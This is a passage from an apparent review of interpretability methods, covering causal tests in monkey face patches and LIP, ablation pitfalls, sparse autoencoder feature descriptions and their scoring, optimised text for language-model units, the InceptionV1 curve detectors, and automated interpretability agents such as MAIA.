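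Stimulation made the monkeys choose "face" significantly more often at 19 of the 31 sites with a d′ above 1. It did so at one of the 55 less selective sites, and that site had a d′ of 0.94. It never significantly shifted choices away from "face". The effect was larger at more face-selective sites, with a correlation of 0.64 when the current arrived 50 to 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. A current in the first 50 milliseconds, before visual signals normally reach the area, had no effect that depended on selectivity.

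Selectivity therefore predicted causal influence much better here than in Morcos's networks. One likely reason is that the experimenters measured selectivity for faces and tested a decision about faces, whereas average accuracy over many classes depends little on any one unit's preferred class. The current also changed the activity of a whole cluster of similar neurons at once, which makes redundancy less of a problem.

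Stimulating neurons can influence a decision that the animal could also make without them. Afraz, Boyden and DiCarlo (2015), in *Optogenetic and pharmacological suppression of spatial clusters of face neurons*, tested whether neurons were needed by silencing small regions while two macaques judged whether a face was male or female. They used a virus to make neurons produce a protein that quiets them in response to light, and switched on a laser in half the trials. At a typical site, the light removed about a third of the spikes that a picture evoked.

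Suppressing neurons with laser light at 17 face-selective sites lowered accuracy by 2.0 percentage points for faces on the opposite side of the visual field, where these neurons mainly respond. At 23 other sites, the light suppressed neurons just as strongly but did not significantly change accuracy. Muscimol, a drug that silences a region about 3 millimetres across, compared with 1 millimetre for the laser, lowered accuracy by 5.5 points at face-selective sites and had no detectable effect at least 2 millimetres away from them.

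The size of the loss correlated with how face-selective a region was (−0.57) and about as strongly with how well its activity distinguished male from female faces (−0.60). Regions that scored high on one measure tended to score high on the other, so the experiment can't separate the two. Afraz and colleagues favour the view that each task relies on the neurons whose activity carries information about it. If they are right, these cells help with the task because they distinguish one face from another, and a preference for faces over objects doesn't show that they do this.

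The causal role of face cells may also extend beyond faces. *The effect of face patch microstimulation on perception of faces and objects* reports that stimulating face patches strongly distorted how macaques perceived faces. The stimulation had no effect on the perception of many other objects, but it did affect some, including apples and cartoon houses. This fits evidence from recordings that face cells respond to features that faces share with other things.

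### Activity that follows a decision without causing it

When a macaque watches moving dots and reports their direction with an eye movement, many neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) fire as if they were adding up the evidence for one answer. Katz, Yates and colleagues (2016), in *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream*, confirmed this pattern and found that fluctuations in the neurons' firing correlated strongly with the animals' choices. Although this activity suggested a causal role, temporarily inactivating LIP showed that the area was not critical for these decisions.

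This result could come from a simple circuit in which one area makes the decision and sends a copy of its running total of the evidence to LIP, which uses the copy to prepare for what comes next. LIP's activity would then predict the choice almost perfectly, including the animal's mistakes, but silencing LIP would not affect the decision. UT Austin's *Dr Alex Huk publishes in Nature* similarly suggests that such signals may reflect secondary processes.

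Other experiments leave open whether LIP has a role. According to *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions*, some studies found that inactivating LIP on one side of the brain biased choices towards that side, while another found no effect. Christopoulos, Kagan and Andersen (2018), in *Lateral intraparietal area (LIP) is largely effector-specific in free-choice decisions*, note that inactivation influences choices when the animal is free to look at either target, and see no strong consensus on what LIP does. Katz and colleagues' finding is therefore best read as applying only to the task they used. It still shows that a strong correlation with choices does not establish that an area is needed to make them.

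The opposite mistake is to conclude that a part exists for one behaviour because removing it damages that behaviour. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried neuroscientists' methods on a classic computer chip, which engineers understand at every level. In one experiment, they removed single transistors from a simulation of the chip while it ran three video games. Some removals stopped only one game. An experimenter who knew nothing about chips might have called the transistors whose removal stopped only Donkey Kong "Donkey Kong transistors", but they carried out basic operations that were not specific to any game.

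Removing a part can cause specific damage even if the part's function is general. Suppose a chip has a circuit that carries a digit when a sum exceeds 15. Removing it would break a program that adds large numbers but not one that adds only small numbers. The circuit would seem specific to the first program, although it does the same job in any program that needs it. Similarly, removing Zhou's bed unit impaired the classification of youth hostels most, so someone who had only the list of damaged classes might have called it a youth hostel unit. Its activating photographs suggest the simpler explanation that it responds to beds, which help to identify several kinds of room.

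### What activates a feature and what the feature does

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Researchers can study what activates a sparse autoencoder feature separately from how the feature affects the model. The autoencoder's encoder weights determine which texts activate the feature, while its decoder weights determine what the feature adds to the model's internal activations. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) describes the encoder as detecting and the decoder as generating. Training links the two sets of weights, but a feature need not be active on the same tokens that it makes more likely.

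*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that was active mainly on sentences about business and competition but made the model write about war when amplified. Together, these observations suggest a feature for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Either observation alone would have suggested a different interpretation, business from the activating texts or armies from the output.

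The group compared several ways of describing features automatically. The usual method gives a language model the texts that activate a feature most and has it write a description. The alternatives instead give it a list of the tokens that the feature promotes, found either by multiplying the feature's decoder weights by the output weights of the model being studied, or by amplifying the feature and recording which tokens' scores change most.

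They then tested the descriptions in two ways. For the input test, another model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not, and the description passed if the first five produced a higher average activation than the other five. For the output test, they separately amplified the feature and two random ones while the model wrote text, and a judge model had to pick which of the three sets of texts fitted the description, so guessing would be right a third of the time.

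Descriptions based on activating texts did better than the two alternatives on the input test but generally worse on the output test. For neurons in one version of Llama 3.1, they passed the input test 86% of the time, compared with 71% and 74% for the alternatives. For one group of autoencoder features in Gemma 2, they passed the output test 49% of the time, compared with 57% and 55% for the alternatives. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

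The researchers also compared the input and output descriptions of 100 features by hand. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features, covered different aspects of the feature for 23, and had no clear relation for 13. For the other 23, the output description was a more general version of the input description. All of these descriptions had passed both tests, so disagreement may be more common among features in general.

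*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) measures the difference with two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that a feature's decoder weights promote most. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list. The output score measures how much amplifying the feature raises the probability of the top token on the list.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2, for example, was active on the word "primary". Its input score was 0.82, but its output score was almost zero. Amplifying it moderately had no clear effect, and amplifying it strongly made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Amplifying it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

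Few of the features Arad and colleagues sampled had both a high input score and a high output score. High input scores were typical of the first half of the network and high output scores of the last third. This makes sense, because early layers process what the text contains and late layers determine the next token. But a low input score doesn't mean a feature's inputs are hard to describe. A feature that was active on "blonde" and promoted "hair" would have an input score of 0, although both its cause and its effect would be obvious.

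The distinction matters for *steering*, in which researchers change a feature's activation to change what the model writes. Arad and colleagues report that choosing features by output score made steering two to three times as effective as in another group's published results. The improvement over their own rerun without this selection was smaller, with scores rising from 0.29 to 0.55 in one layer and from 0.39 to 0.47 in another. The averages with selection also exclude every concept whose feature had a low output score. Asking for the concept in the prompt scored higher than steering, at 1.07.

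*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found that the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour are not the best ones for steering it. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026) compared coefficients used to select features with the measured effects of small changes to those features. In four settings, the coefficients were typically 130 to 400 times as large as the effects and had the wrong sign for 21 to 50% of the pairs tested, where 50% is the error rate expected from guessing at random.

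A feature's effect can also change with the strength of the intervention. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied features whose most activating texts suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer". Under steering, the features in one model switched to producing a contemplative voice, and those in another switched to writing as "we". The label therefore described what the features did only within a range of activation. Some features have effects that no list of tokens would reveal. According to *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026), a feature can change which earlier words the model draws information from, without matching any recognisable token on either side.

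### What interventions can miss or distort

Removing one unit at a time will miss redundant units, like the two identical dog detectors. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a real case of three features that could each stand in for the others. Suppressing any one of them left unrelated tasks intact, but suppressing all three at the same strength reduced the model's answers to placeholder text. Testing every combination is rarely practical, because a layer with 256 units has 32,640 pairs and almost 2.8 million groups of three. Leavitt and Morcos note that Amjad and colleagues (2018) found no benefit of selectivity when they removed single units, but found signs of one when they removed units cumulatively.

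A living brain can also compensate for a silenced area. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation* reports that monkeys compensated for the resulting deficits on two time scales. If silencing an area lowers an animal's accuracy by 10 points for the first 100 trials and not at all for the next 900, the average loss is one point, which an experimenter could easily miss. Optogenetics avoids part of this problem because the experimenter can switch the light on and off at random from trial to trial. But in the 2015 face experiment, it left about two thirds of the evoked spikes at a typical site, so the 2-point loss probably understates how much the animals relied on those neurons.

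Interventions can also exaggerate a unit's importance by putting the system into a state it never normally enters. Suppose unit u has an activation of 10 for every image, unit v has an activation of 8 for dogs and 2 for other things, and a later unit signals a dog when u + v exceeds 15. The total is 18 for dogs and 12 for everything else. If u is set to zero, the total never exceeds 8 and the network never detects a dog, even though u carries no information about the image. Setting u to its average of 10 instead would change nothing.

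However, Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their average activation did more damage than fixing them at zero. One possible reason is that many units are inactive most of the time. A unit that gives 10 for one image in ten and 0 for the rest has an average of 1, a value it never takes. Researchers can instead substitute the unit's activation for another image. This keeps each unit within its normal range but can still produce combinations of activations that no image would.

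Amplification carries the same risk. To calculate the output score, Arad and colleagues added ten times the activation of the strongest feature in the prompt. This quickly finds features that can affect the output, but it doesn't show what they do at their usual strength. Gur-Arieh and colleagues needed similarly unusual conditions to activate many of the features that had never been active on any text in a large dataset. In one part of the network, 62% of these inactive features responded to at least one specially written input. Most of the successful inputs were just a start-of-text marker followed by a single token.

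Electrical stimulation makes neighbouring neurons fire together in a way that no picture would. The comparison with less selective sites in the 2006 experiment is therefore essential. The current was just as unnatural at those sites, but it rarely changed the monkeys' choices.

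## Maximally activating text for units in language models

Gradient ascent works on an image because a pixel can become slightly brighter, but text can't change in such small steps. A language model has a fixed vocabulary, often of 50,000 tokens or more, and converts each token into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that its first layer can process. A computer can calculate how changing those numbers would affect a unit's activation, but almost all possible lists don't match any token.

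Suppose an embedding were a single number x, with "cat" at 0 and "dog" at 1, and a unit's activation were 40x(1 − x). Gradient ascent would stop at x = 0.5, where the activation is 10, but changing x to the value for either token would reduce the activation to 0. *Fluent dreaming for language models* (Thompson, Straznickas and Sklar, 2024) reports that an earlier attempt to optimise embeddings for BERT ran into this problem.

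*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) measured the effect of restricting inputs to real tokens. It searched for a 20-token suffix that would push a model's activations towards a target associated with German. When the embeddings could take any value, Gemma-2-2B produced German in 97% of 30 tests and Qwen3-1.7B in 93%. Searching over real tokens gave lower rates.

Trying every text is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁵⁶ texts of 12 tokens. Most researchers therefore use natural exemplars. They run the model on a large collection of text, record the unit's activation at every token and keep the passages with the highest values. Some label the unit with its top tokens. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) ran 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text through the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B,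 and labelled 99% of 131,072 sparse autoencoder features with the five tokens that activated each one most. Such labels are easy to produce, but they leave out the context that made the tokens activate the feature.

### Having one model describe another's units

Nobody can read the exemplars for hundreds of thousands of units. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe the neurons of an older model, GPT-2. They first collected the passages that activated a neuron most, then gave them to GPT-4 as a list of tokens with activations rescaled to run from 0 to 10. In an example from *Circuit Insights* (2025), "the" has an activation of 2 and "most" has an activation of 10. GPT-4 then wrote a short description of what the neuron responded to.

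To score the description, they gave GPT-4 only the description and some passages, and had it predict the activation at each token. The score is the correlation between the actual activations a and the predictions p:

r = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(pᵢ − p̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(pᵢ − p̄)²].

If the activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 2 and 10 and the predictions are 0, 0, 0 and 10, r is 0.98. If the predictions are 0, 0, 10 and 0, r is −0.14. The score depends on the pattern of the predictions, not their size, so doubling every prediction would leave r unchanged.

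According to OpenAI's summary of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, just over 1,000 of GPT-2's 307,200 neurons had descriptions scoring at least 0.8, and the vast majority scored poorly. The test passages included the ones that activated the neuron most, which raised the scores. When *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) scored descriptions on random passages alone, the scores were significantly lower. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) tested the stricter claim that a neuron is active on all texts about a concept and no others. Even GPT-4's most confident descriptions had high error rates, and changing the neurons' activations gave little evidence that the neurons had the causal role the descriptions implied.

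Predicting activations token by token was also expensive. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) introduced cheaper ways to test descriptions of sparse autoencoder features. In *detection*, a model reads the description and decides whether a whole passage activates the feature. In *fuzzing*, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and decides whether the feature activates on those tokens. With 100 passages per feature, detection cost about $590 per 100,000 features, while token-by-token prediction cost $18,700. EleutherAI, the research group behind the work, estimated that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

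According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), these two systems dominate current practice. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) used a typical recent version to compare ordinary language models with one trained to have few active neurons. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the passages that activated the neuron most, then used its description to classify twenty passages, ten of which activated the neuron. It was right 87% of the time for the sparse model and 67% for an ordinary model of the same width. Guessing would score 50%.

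Testing a feature's description on equal numbers of passages that do and don't activate the feature makes the description look more precise than it is. If a feature is active in one passage in 10,000 and its description gives the right prediction for 95% of both active and inactive passages, it will wrongly flag about 500 inactive passages for every active one. Harder negative examples help expose this imprecision. *From Input to Output* (2026) has a model write prompts that should activate the feature and closely related prompts that should not. The description "dogs" might then have to exclude wolves, a distinction that random passages would rarely test.

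### How reliable the scores are

van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, scored the same features repeatedly while changing one part of the procedure at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, which is 1 if a feature always gets the same score. For detection, rewording the description gave a reliability of 0.82 in one model and 0.93 in the other. Drawing a different random sample of activating passages gave only 0.18 and 0.07. The average score over all features hardly moved, but the ten highest-scoring features in one sample overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict. A researcher could therefore use such scores to describe a large group of features, but not to pick out the best ones from a single run.

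A high score on a fuzzing test doesn't require reading the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing tests for 500 GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a public website of feature descriptions. Neuronpedia had cut most activating passages so that the token with the strongest activation was in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, where 0.5 is chance, while the language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838. Neuronpedia had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the code. When the marks on the inactive passages were placed at random, the rule's score fell to 0.880.

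The language models may not have used this shortcut. In the few cases where the middle token suggested the wrong answer, they rarely gave that answer. But their scores can't show that a description is good if a rule that ignores the description scores higher. Chen also had models predict activations token by token, as Bills's group had, on passages cut at random positions. One commercial model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.33 with the real activations, compared with 0.01 when it received the description of a different feature. The descriptions therefore carry information, though much less than a score near 1 would suggest. As a further check, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* recommends routine comparisons with an untrained transformer.

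### A neuron with three apparent meanings

All these methods start from exemplars, so a misleading set of exemplars will produce a misleading description. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, showed how easily this can happen. They ran about 625,000 sentences from four datasets through BERT and looked at the ten sentences in each dataset that most activated a given neuron in the last layer.

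For neuron 221, the top questions from Quora were about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from a set of Wikipedia passages began with a date and described historical events. The top sentences from novels described characters taking a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket. Each set suggested a clear concept, but the three concepts did not resemble one another.

Annotators then judged sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for single neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions in activation space, and 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. A clear pattern among the top ten sentences is therefore weak evidence that the model uses that neuron to represent anything in particular. Neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four datasets.

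This happens because BERT gives sentences with similar meanings similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of activation space. In a layer with two units, for example, Quora's questions about songs might be at (6, 5) and its questions about recipes at (2, 5), while Wikipedia's sentences about dates are at (6, −5) and those about rivers at (2, −5). The first unit's top exemplars are then songs in Quora and dates in Wikipedia, although its activation is 6 for both. Only the second unit distinguishes them. The questions about songs appear together because they are close together in activation space, and the first unit may not encode songs or dates.

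Bolukbasi and colleagues found support for this account. A simple classifier could identify a sentence's dataset from its activations, and the top sentences for neurons with a clear pattern tended to be about as close together as near neighbours. Human error also contributed, since some annotators found patterns far more readily than others.

Some relations between neurons and tokens did hold across datasets. The group divided each dataset into five equal parts by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of each common token rose or fell steadily from part to part, a trend that top exemplars alone can't reveal. This happened for 28% of neuron–token pairs in the Quora data, compared with 1.7% expected by chance. Only 1.9% of pairs showed a steady trend in all four datasets, but chance would produce almost none.

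The group recommended testing every interpretation on several datasets. This helps only partly, because no dataset covers everything a model might process. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in a large autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B were never active in 10 million tokens of web text. With a dataset closer to the model's training data, only 1% stayed inactive. Disagreements between datasets also don't always come from differences in subject matter. Van der Ben and colleagues compared two general datasets of web text and found that the ten features with the best simulation scores on each overlapped less than chance would predict.

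Sampling passages from the whole activation range is another partial remedy. In experiments by Paulo and colleagues, descriptions based only on top passages were specific and good at excluding inactive text, but often missed passages that activated the feature weakly. Descriptions based on the whole range covered more of these passages but were sometimes too vague to be useful. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) scores descriptions across the whole range. It sorts documents into bins by their highest activation, with a separate bin for inactive ones, and has a model predict each document's bin from the description.

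Weak activations may simply be harder to describe. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) used no descriptions and instead asked people and language models to find the passage that didn't belong in a set. Both did better when the activating passages came from the upper part of the activation range.

### Searching for text that activates a unit

Thompson and colleagues showed that researchers can also synthesise text for a unit. Their search maximises

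L(t) = f(t) − λC(t),

where f(t) is the unit's activation for text t. C(t) measures how unexpected the text is to a language model, by averaging −log p over its tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to each token. It averages 3.7 for 12-token pieces of ordinary text, and values up to about 6 are not unusual. The weight λ therefore controls an equivalent of the image prior, one that favours fluent text.

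Two of their results for the same neuron show the trade-off. A fluent text ending in "so for example" had an activation of 7.34 and a C of 3.48, while a more unusual text ending in "for EX'd example" had an activation of 8.85 and a C of 7.25. The unusual text scores higher when λ = 0.1 (8.13 versus 6.99), but the fluent one scores higher when λ = 1 (3.86 versus 1.60). No single λ suits every unit, so the search keeps eight texts at once, each with its own λ between 0.1 and 10.

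The algorithm starts with texts made of random tokens. For each position in each text, it uses the gradient to estimate how much every token in the vocabulary would improve L, and keeps the 512 most promising. It makes 32 copies of each text, each with one token replaced by one of these candidates, and runs all 256 copies through the model to get their true scores. It needs the true scores because the gradient describes tiny changes to the embedding, and replacing a token is a large change. It then keeps the best copy for each λ. After 300 rounds, it has tested 76,800 texts.

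Thompson and colleagues applied this to Pythia-12B, an open model from 2023. One neuron in layer 10 responded strongly to "for example", "i.e." and the Spanish "ejemplo". The search also found strong responses to misspellings such as "exmaple", and even stronger ones to combinations such as "i.e. for example", which would be very hard to find in natural text. The stronger response to combinations suggests that the neuron adds up evidence from several phrases. These combinations resemble the supernormal rod that combined several features attractive to gull chicks.

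Sixty runs of the search for this neuron reached maximum activations from 2.4 to 10.2, so a single run could miss the pattern. Below an activation of about 5, the neuron responded to many other things. For a neuron in layer 3, the synthetic texts produced higher activations than the best exemplar but had no pattern that the researchers could easily decipher. They also tried random directions in the model's activation space. When they allowed only reasonably fluent text, the best passages from 100 million tokens of natural text did slightly better than the synthetic ones. Much of the advantage of synthetic text therefore came from being unlike normal language.

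### Better searches and an unexpected result about fluency

*ContextBench* (Graham, Stevinson and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to 205 sparse autoencoder features. It also tested two additions to the method. In one, GPT-4o suggests new versions of the text, and in the other, a second model rewrites everything except the most effective tokens. Among texts within a set range of fluency, those from the original method activated the feature more strongly than the best natural exemplar for 95% of features, and those from the version with the second model did so for 97%. Texts that GPT-4o wrote from a feature's description and exemplars did so for only 17%.

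Some synthetic texts corrected mistaken interpretations of features. The exemplars for one feature suggested that it responded to recent celebrities, but famous people from the past activated it more. Another feature's description misled GPT-4o, but the search showed that the feature responded mostly to the number "1".

*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2026) addressed searches that get stuck. The method first builds several groups of texts from tokens the model considers likely, then improves the texts by replacing tokens. In a test on 486 features of Gemma 2 2B, it found a higher activation than the 2024 method for 79% of the features, and a higher activation than an older search, which ignored fluency, for 70%.

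They then questioned whether fluency matters. Three raters used a five-point scale to rate how clearly texts for 60 features contained each feature's pattern. Adding a fluency penalty to the older search made no significant difference, and texts with higher activations tended to be easier to interpret whether or not they were fluent. This differs from images, where a search without a prior usually produces noise. One reason may be that every token is a piece of readable text, so the vocabulary acts as a prior. But the raters saw the feature's description and exemplars alongside each text, so they could recognise a pattern they already knew, which is easier than discovering it from the synthetic text.

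### Which lessons from vision apply to text

Correlated features, unrepresentative top exemplars and searches that stop at local maxima cause problems for text as well as images. The suppression seen in V4 neurons has no close equivalent, because a sparse autoencoder feature is already zero on nearly all text.

It is less clear whether a model processes synthetic text the way it processes natural exemplars. In vision, Geirhos and colleagues found that optimised images and photographs produced different activations through most of a network. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, found a similar difference between natural prompts and prompts optimised to have the same effect on a model's output. A simple classifier could distinguish optimised from natural prompts using a small number of activations. But silencing those activations affected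 both kinds of prompt about equally in most layers, so the difference may not mean that the model relies on separate mechanisms. These prompts were also optimised for an output rather than a unit, so a closer test would compare a unit's synthetic texts with its natural exemplars, layer by layer.

None of these studies repeated the Tübingen group's forced-choice test with text. The advantage of natural exemplars might not hold for text, because "exmaple" is much easier to read than most optimised images.

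## Combining evidence to test an account of a unit

Researchers often draw their first description of a unit from a few striking pictures. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, accept this use of pictures but argue that researchers must then turn the description into a hypothesis and state what result would contradict it. They think pictures of the input that most activates a unit encourage three assumptions that often go untested: that the picture is representative of the unit's behaviour, that the unit handles a distinct part of the task, and that the unit is typical of the network.

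Saliency maps are heatmaps meant to show which parts of a picture led to a network's decision. In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues replaced the weights of trained networks with random ones and found that many methods still produced nearly the same maps. Many maps also looked like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The maps had seemed convincing because people also pay attention to edges. Looking only at maps for the trained network could not have revealed the problem.

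Leavitt and Morcos show how to strengthen a hypothesis in steps. The claim "Feature-selective neurons are the foundation of a network's function" can't be falsified because "foundation" is too vague. "If selectivity matters, selective neurons should exist" is falsifiable, but finding such neurons would prove little. A better version predicts that ablating selective neurons will lower accuracy. The strongest version predicts that ablating neurons selective for curves will lower accuracy on pictures of round objects, in proportion to each neuron's selectivity. For example, ablating neurons with selectivities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 should cause losses in the ratio 1:2:4. Equal losses of two points each would fit the weaker prediction but contradict the stronger one. The strongest version also includes a rival hypothesis, that removing a direction shared by many neurons will do more damage than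 removing single neurons.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that a falsifiable claim would need a stable causal unit, predictable effects of interventions and clear criteria for success. According to the paper, methods that intervene on a network come closer to this standard but still fall short.

### Ten curve detectors

Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, studied ten units in an early layer of GoogLeNet (InceptionV1). They divided the statement "these units detect curves" into four claims:

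- *Causality:* curves activate the units, rather than something that tends to accompany curves.
- *Generality:* the units respond to curves of many sizes, colours and textures.
- *Purity:* the units have no unrelated second role.
- *Family:* the ten units together cover every orientation.

The first test used optimised images. Every search produced a curve, even when it also rewarded differences between the images. This is evidence that curves cause the unit to activate, because the search adds whatever raises the activation. It is also evidence against the unit having a second, equally strong preference. The images also contained short lines at right angles to the curve, which nobody has fully explained.

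A search for the peak can miss weaker preferences, so the group sampled photographs from the whole activation range of one unit. The unit's total, before negative values were set to zero, averaged about −200 and was positive in only 11% of cases. The most activating photographs contained curves like the one in the optimised image. Weakly activating ones tended to contain curves that were too flat or slightly turned. Totals near zero came mostly from straight lines and pictures without arcs. The most negative totals came from curves turned more than 45° away, a suppression that the optimised image had not shown.

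Many of the top photographs showed clocks, so the label "clock detector" would have fitted them too. To find out what in each photograph had activated the unit, the group multiplied each activation in the preceding layer by its weight. They then synthesised an image of the contributing features, and it showed curves.

Cammarata also sorted more than 800 photographs by hand without seeing the unit's activations. Strong activations corresponded closely to the photographs he had labelled as curves. But weak activations are far more common, and many came from photographs in which he had seen no curve. When the group weighted each activation by how often it occurs, curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of the unit's total output.

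The other 45% is the weakest point in the case for purity. The group attributes it to labelling errors and noise. Cammarata had looked at so many curves that he began to see afterimages, and the synthesised images revealed subtle curves that he had missed. But the synthesised images show the features that feed into a curve detector, so they might look curved even if the photograph contained only scattered edges. Labels from someone who didn't know the hypothesis would be better evidence.

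Photographs don't come with measurements of orientation and radius, so the group drew its own curves, as physiologists do. Some drawings produced activations 24 standard deviations above the dataset average. The unit responded to curves with a wide range of radii, regardless of colour, which supports generality. It also responded to a wider range of orientations for tight curves than for gentle ones. This is expected because an arc of length L and radius r turns through L/r radians. A 30-pixel arc turns through 57° if its radius is 30 pixels but only 29° if its radius is 60, so the tighter arc is more likely to include the orientation that most strongly activates the unit.

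The group then drew angles to test whether the unit responded to any shape with suitably oriented edges. An angle activated the unit when one of its sides lined up with the preferred curve, and rounding the corner raised the activation further. The unit therefore prefers curves but also responds somewhat to edges. Barely visible changes in a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

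Drawings can also mislead. In tests with drawings, one unit in the next layer seemed to detect upward curves, but it also had puzzling responses at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responded to the tops of cups and pans seen at an angle.

### Reading the weights and writing new ones

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) reconstructed the curve-detection algorithm from the network's weights. Early layers detect short edges and combine them into lines and small curves. Each curve unit has positive weights for lines and small curves that lie along its preferred arc, and the ten units' weights are roughly rotated copies of one another. The weights explain why edges and angles partly activate the units. They can also be used to check whether the units detect only curves, without relying on a choice of images, since a second role would need its own weights.

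The researchers also tested their account by writing a small program that set the weights for hundreds of neurons across five layers, building up to curve detectors. *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* (Olah, 2020) presents this as one answer to how researchers know they aren't fooling themselves. The hand-written curve units responded to drawn curves much as the originals did, over a range of radii and orientations. They did not reproduce the originals' tolerance of colour and texture, so the account was incomplete.

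The hand-written units also had to work inside the network. *200 COP in MI*, a list of open research problems, says that inserting them mostly recovered the original performance. It gives no figure, and one of its open questions is how much performance researchers can recover. A useful figure would include the accuracy with the curve units removed as a baseline. Suppose accuracy is 70% originally and 69% with the replacements. If removing the units lowers it to 64%, the replacements have restored five of the six lost points. If removal lowers it only to 68.9%, they have restored just 0.1 of the 1.1 lost points.

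Olah also reports that removing a different unit, a detector for animal heads and necks facing right, made the network misclassify animals that faced right. This is close to what Leavitt and Morcos want, because the unit's description predicts which pictures the network should misclassify. *Curve Detectors* doesn't include the corresponding test, which would compare accuracy on round and straight-edged objects after removing the curve units.

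### The missing orientations

The family claim was only partly right, because the ten units left two large gaps in orientation and some smaller ones. The group thought that "double curve" units, which each respond to curves in two orientations, helped to fill these gaps.

Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, used sparse autoencoders to look for the missing orientations. She trained them on activations from five early layers and tested the learned features with the same kind of drawn curves. Some features closely matched the known units, and others responded to orientations in the gaps. She also viewed photographs from ten intervals of each feature's activation so that the top examples would not mislead her.

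One double curve unit split mainly into three features, one for each of the two curves and one that still responded to both. Gorton suspected that the third was a failure of the autoencoder, so she trained two more autoencoders with stronger sparsity penalties. As she had expected, the double feature's maximum activation fell and the single-curve features' maximum activations rose. But changing the penalty changes what an autoencoder learns, so this trend doesn't prove that the network itself keeps the two curves separate. She calls the work a very early report that contains examples but no systematic defense of the general trend.

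Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) argue in *Structuring Sparsity* that dividing the orientations among separate features is a product of the method. They trained a variant of the sparse autoencoder that learns small groups of directions, called blocks, instead of single directions. One block was active for curves of every orientation. As a drawn curve turned through 360°, the block's output traced a closed path, which they broke down into waves that repeat once, twice, three times or more per turn. The first three accounted for 59%, 18% and 12% of the variation. The wave that repeats twice has the same value after the curve turns by 180°. They think this explains why some families of curve units don't distinguish between orientations 180° apart.

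A method designed to find blocks will tend to find them, so a single block is not proof that the network treats all curves as one feature. In artificial data with known structure, the block methods recovered 93 to 97% of the variance of each part, compared with about 53% for an ordinary sparse autoencoder, which shows that they work when such structure exists. To test whether the network has such structure, researchers would need to alter the block's output and check whether later layers respond as the account predicts.

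The measured responses of the ten units are valid whichever account is right, but the choice of unit to remove in a causal test depends on the account. If all the curve units are partial views of one shared structure, removing one may do little damage because its neighbours represent nearly the same curves.

### Agents that run the experiments

Cammarata's group expected to spend a week on the curve units but spent months. Olah said his team understood about 3,000 of GoogLeNet's roughly 10,000 neurons quite well. Because this work is slow, some researchers have built AI agents to do part of it.

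*A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham et al., 2024) introduced MAIA, which gives a vision-language model tools for experimenting on another network. The agent can retrieve a unit's natural exemplars, generate pictures from text, edit existing pictures and measure the unit's activation for each one. It writes a short program that combines these tools, then examines the results, revises its hypothesis and repeats. For the unit whose top photographs showed clocks, the agent could edit a picture to make the clock square and generate a picture of a rainbow. If the unit responded weakly to the square clock and strongly to the rainbow, the "clock" hypothesis would fail.

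Researchers still use this design. *AnyBottle* (2026) uses MAIA to label learned visual features. Its instructions call for one to three prompts or edits per experiment and require the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. The agent stops earlier if it is confident, which is a weak rule if nobody checks the result.

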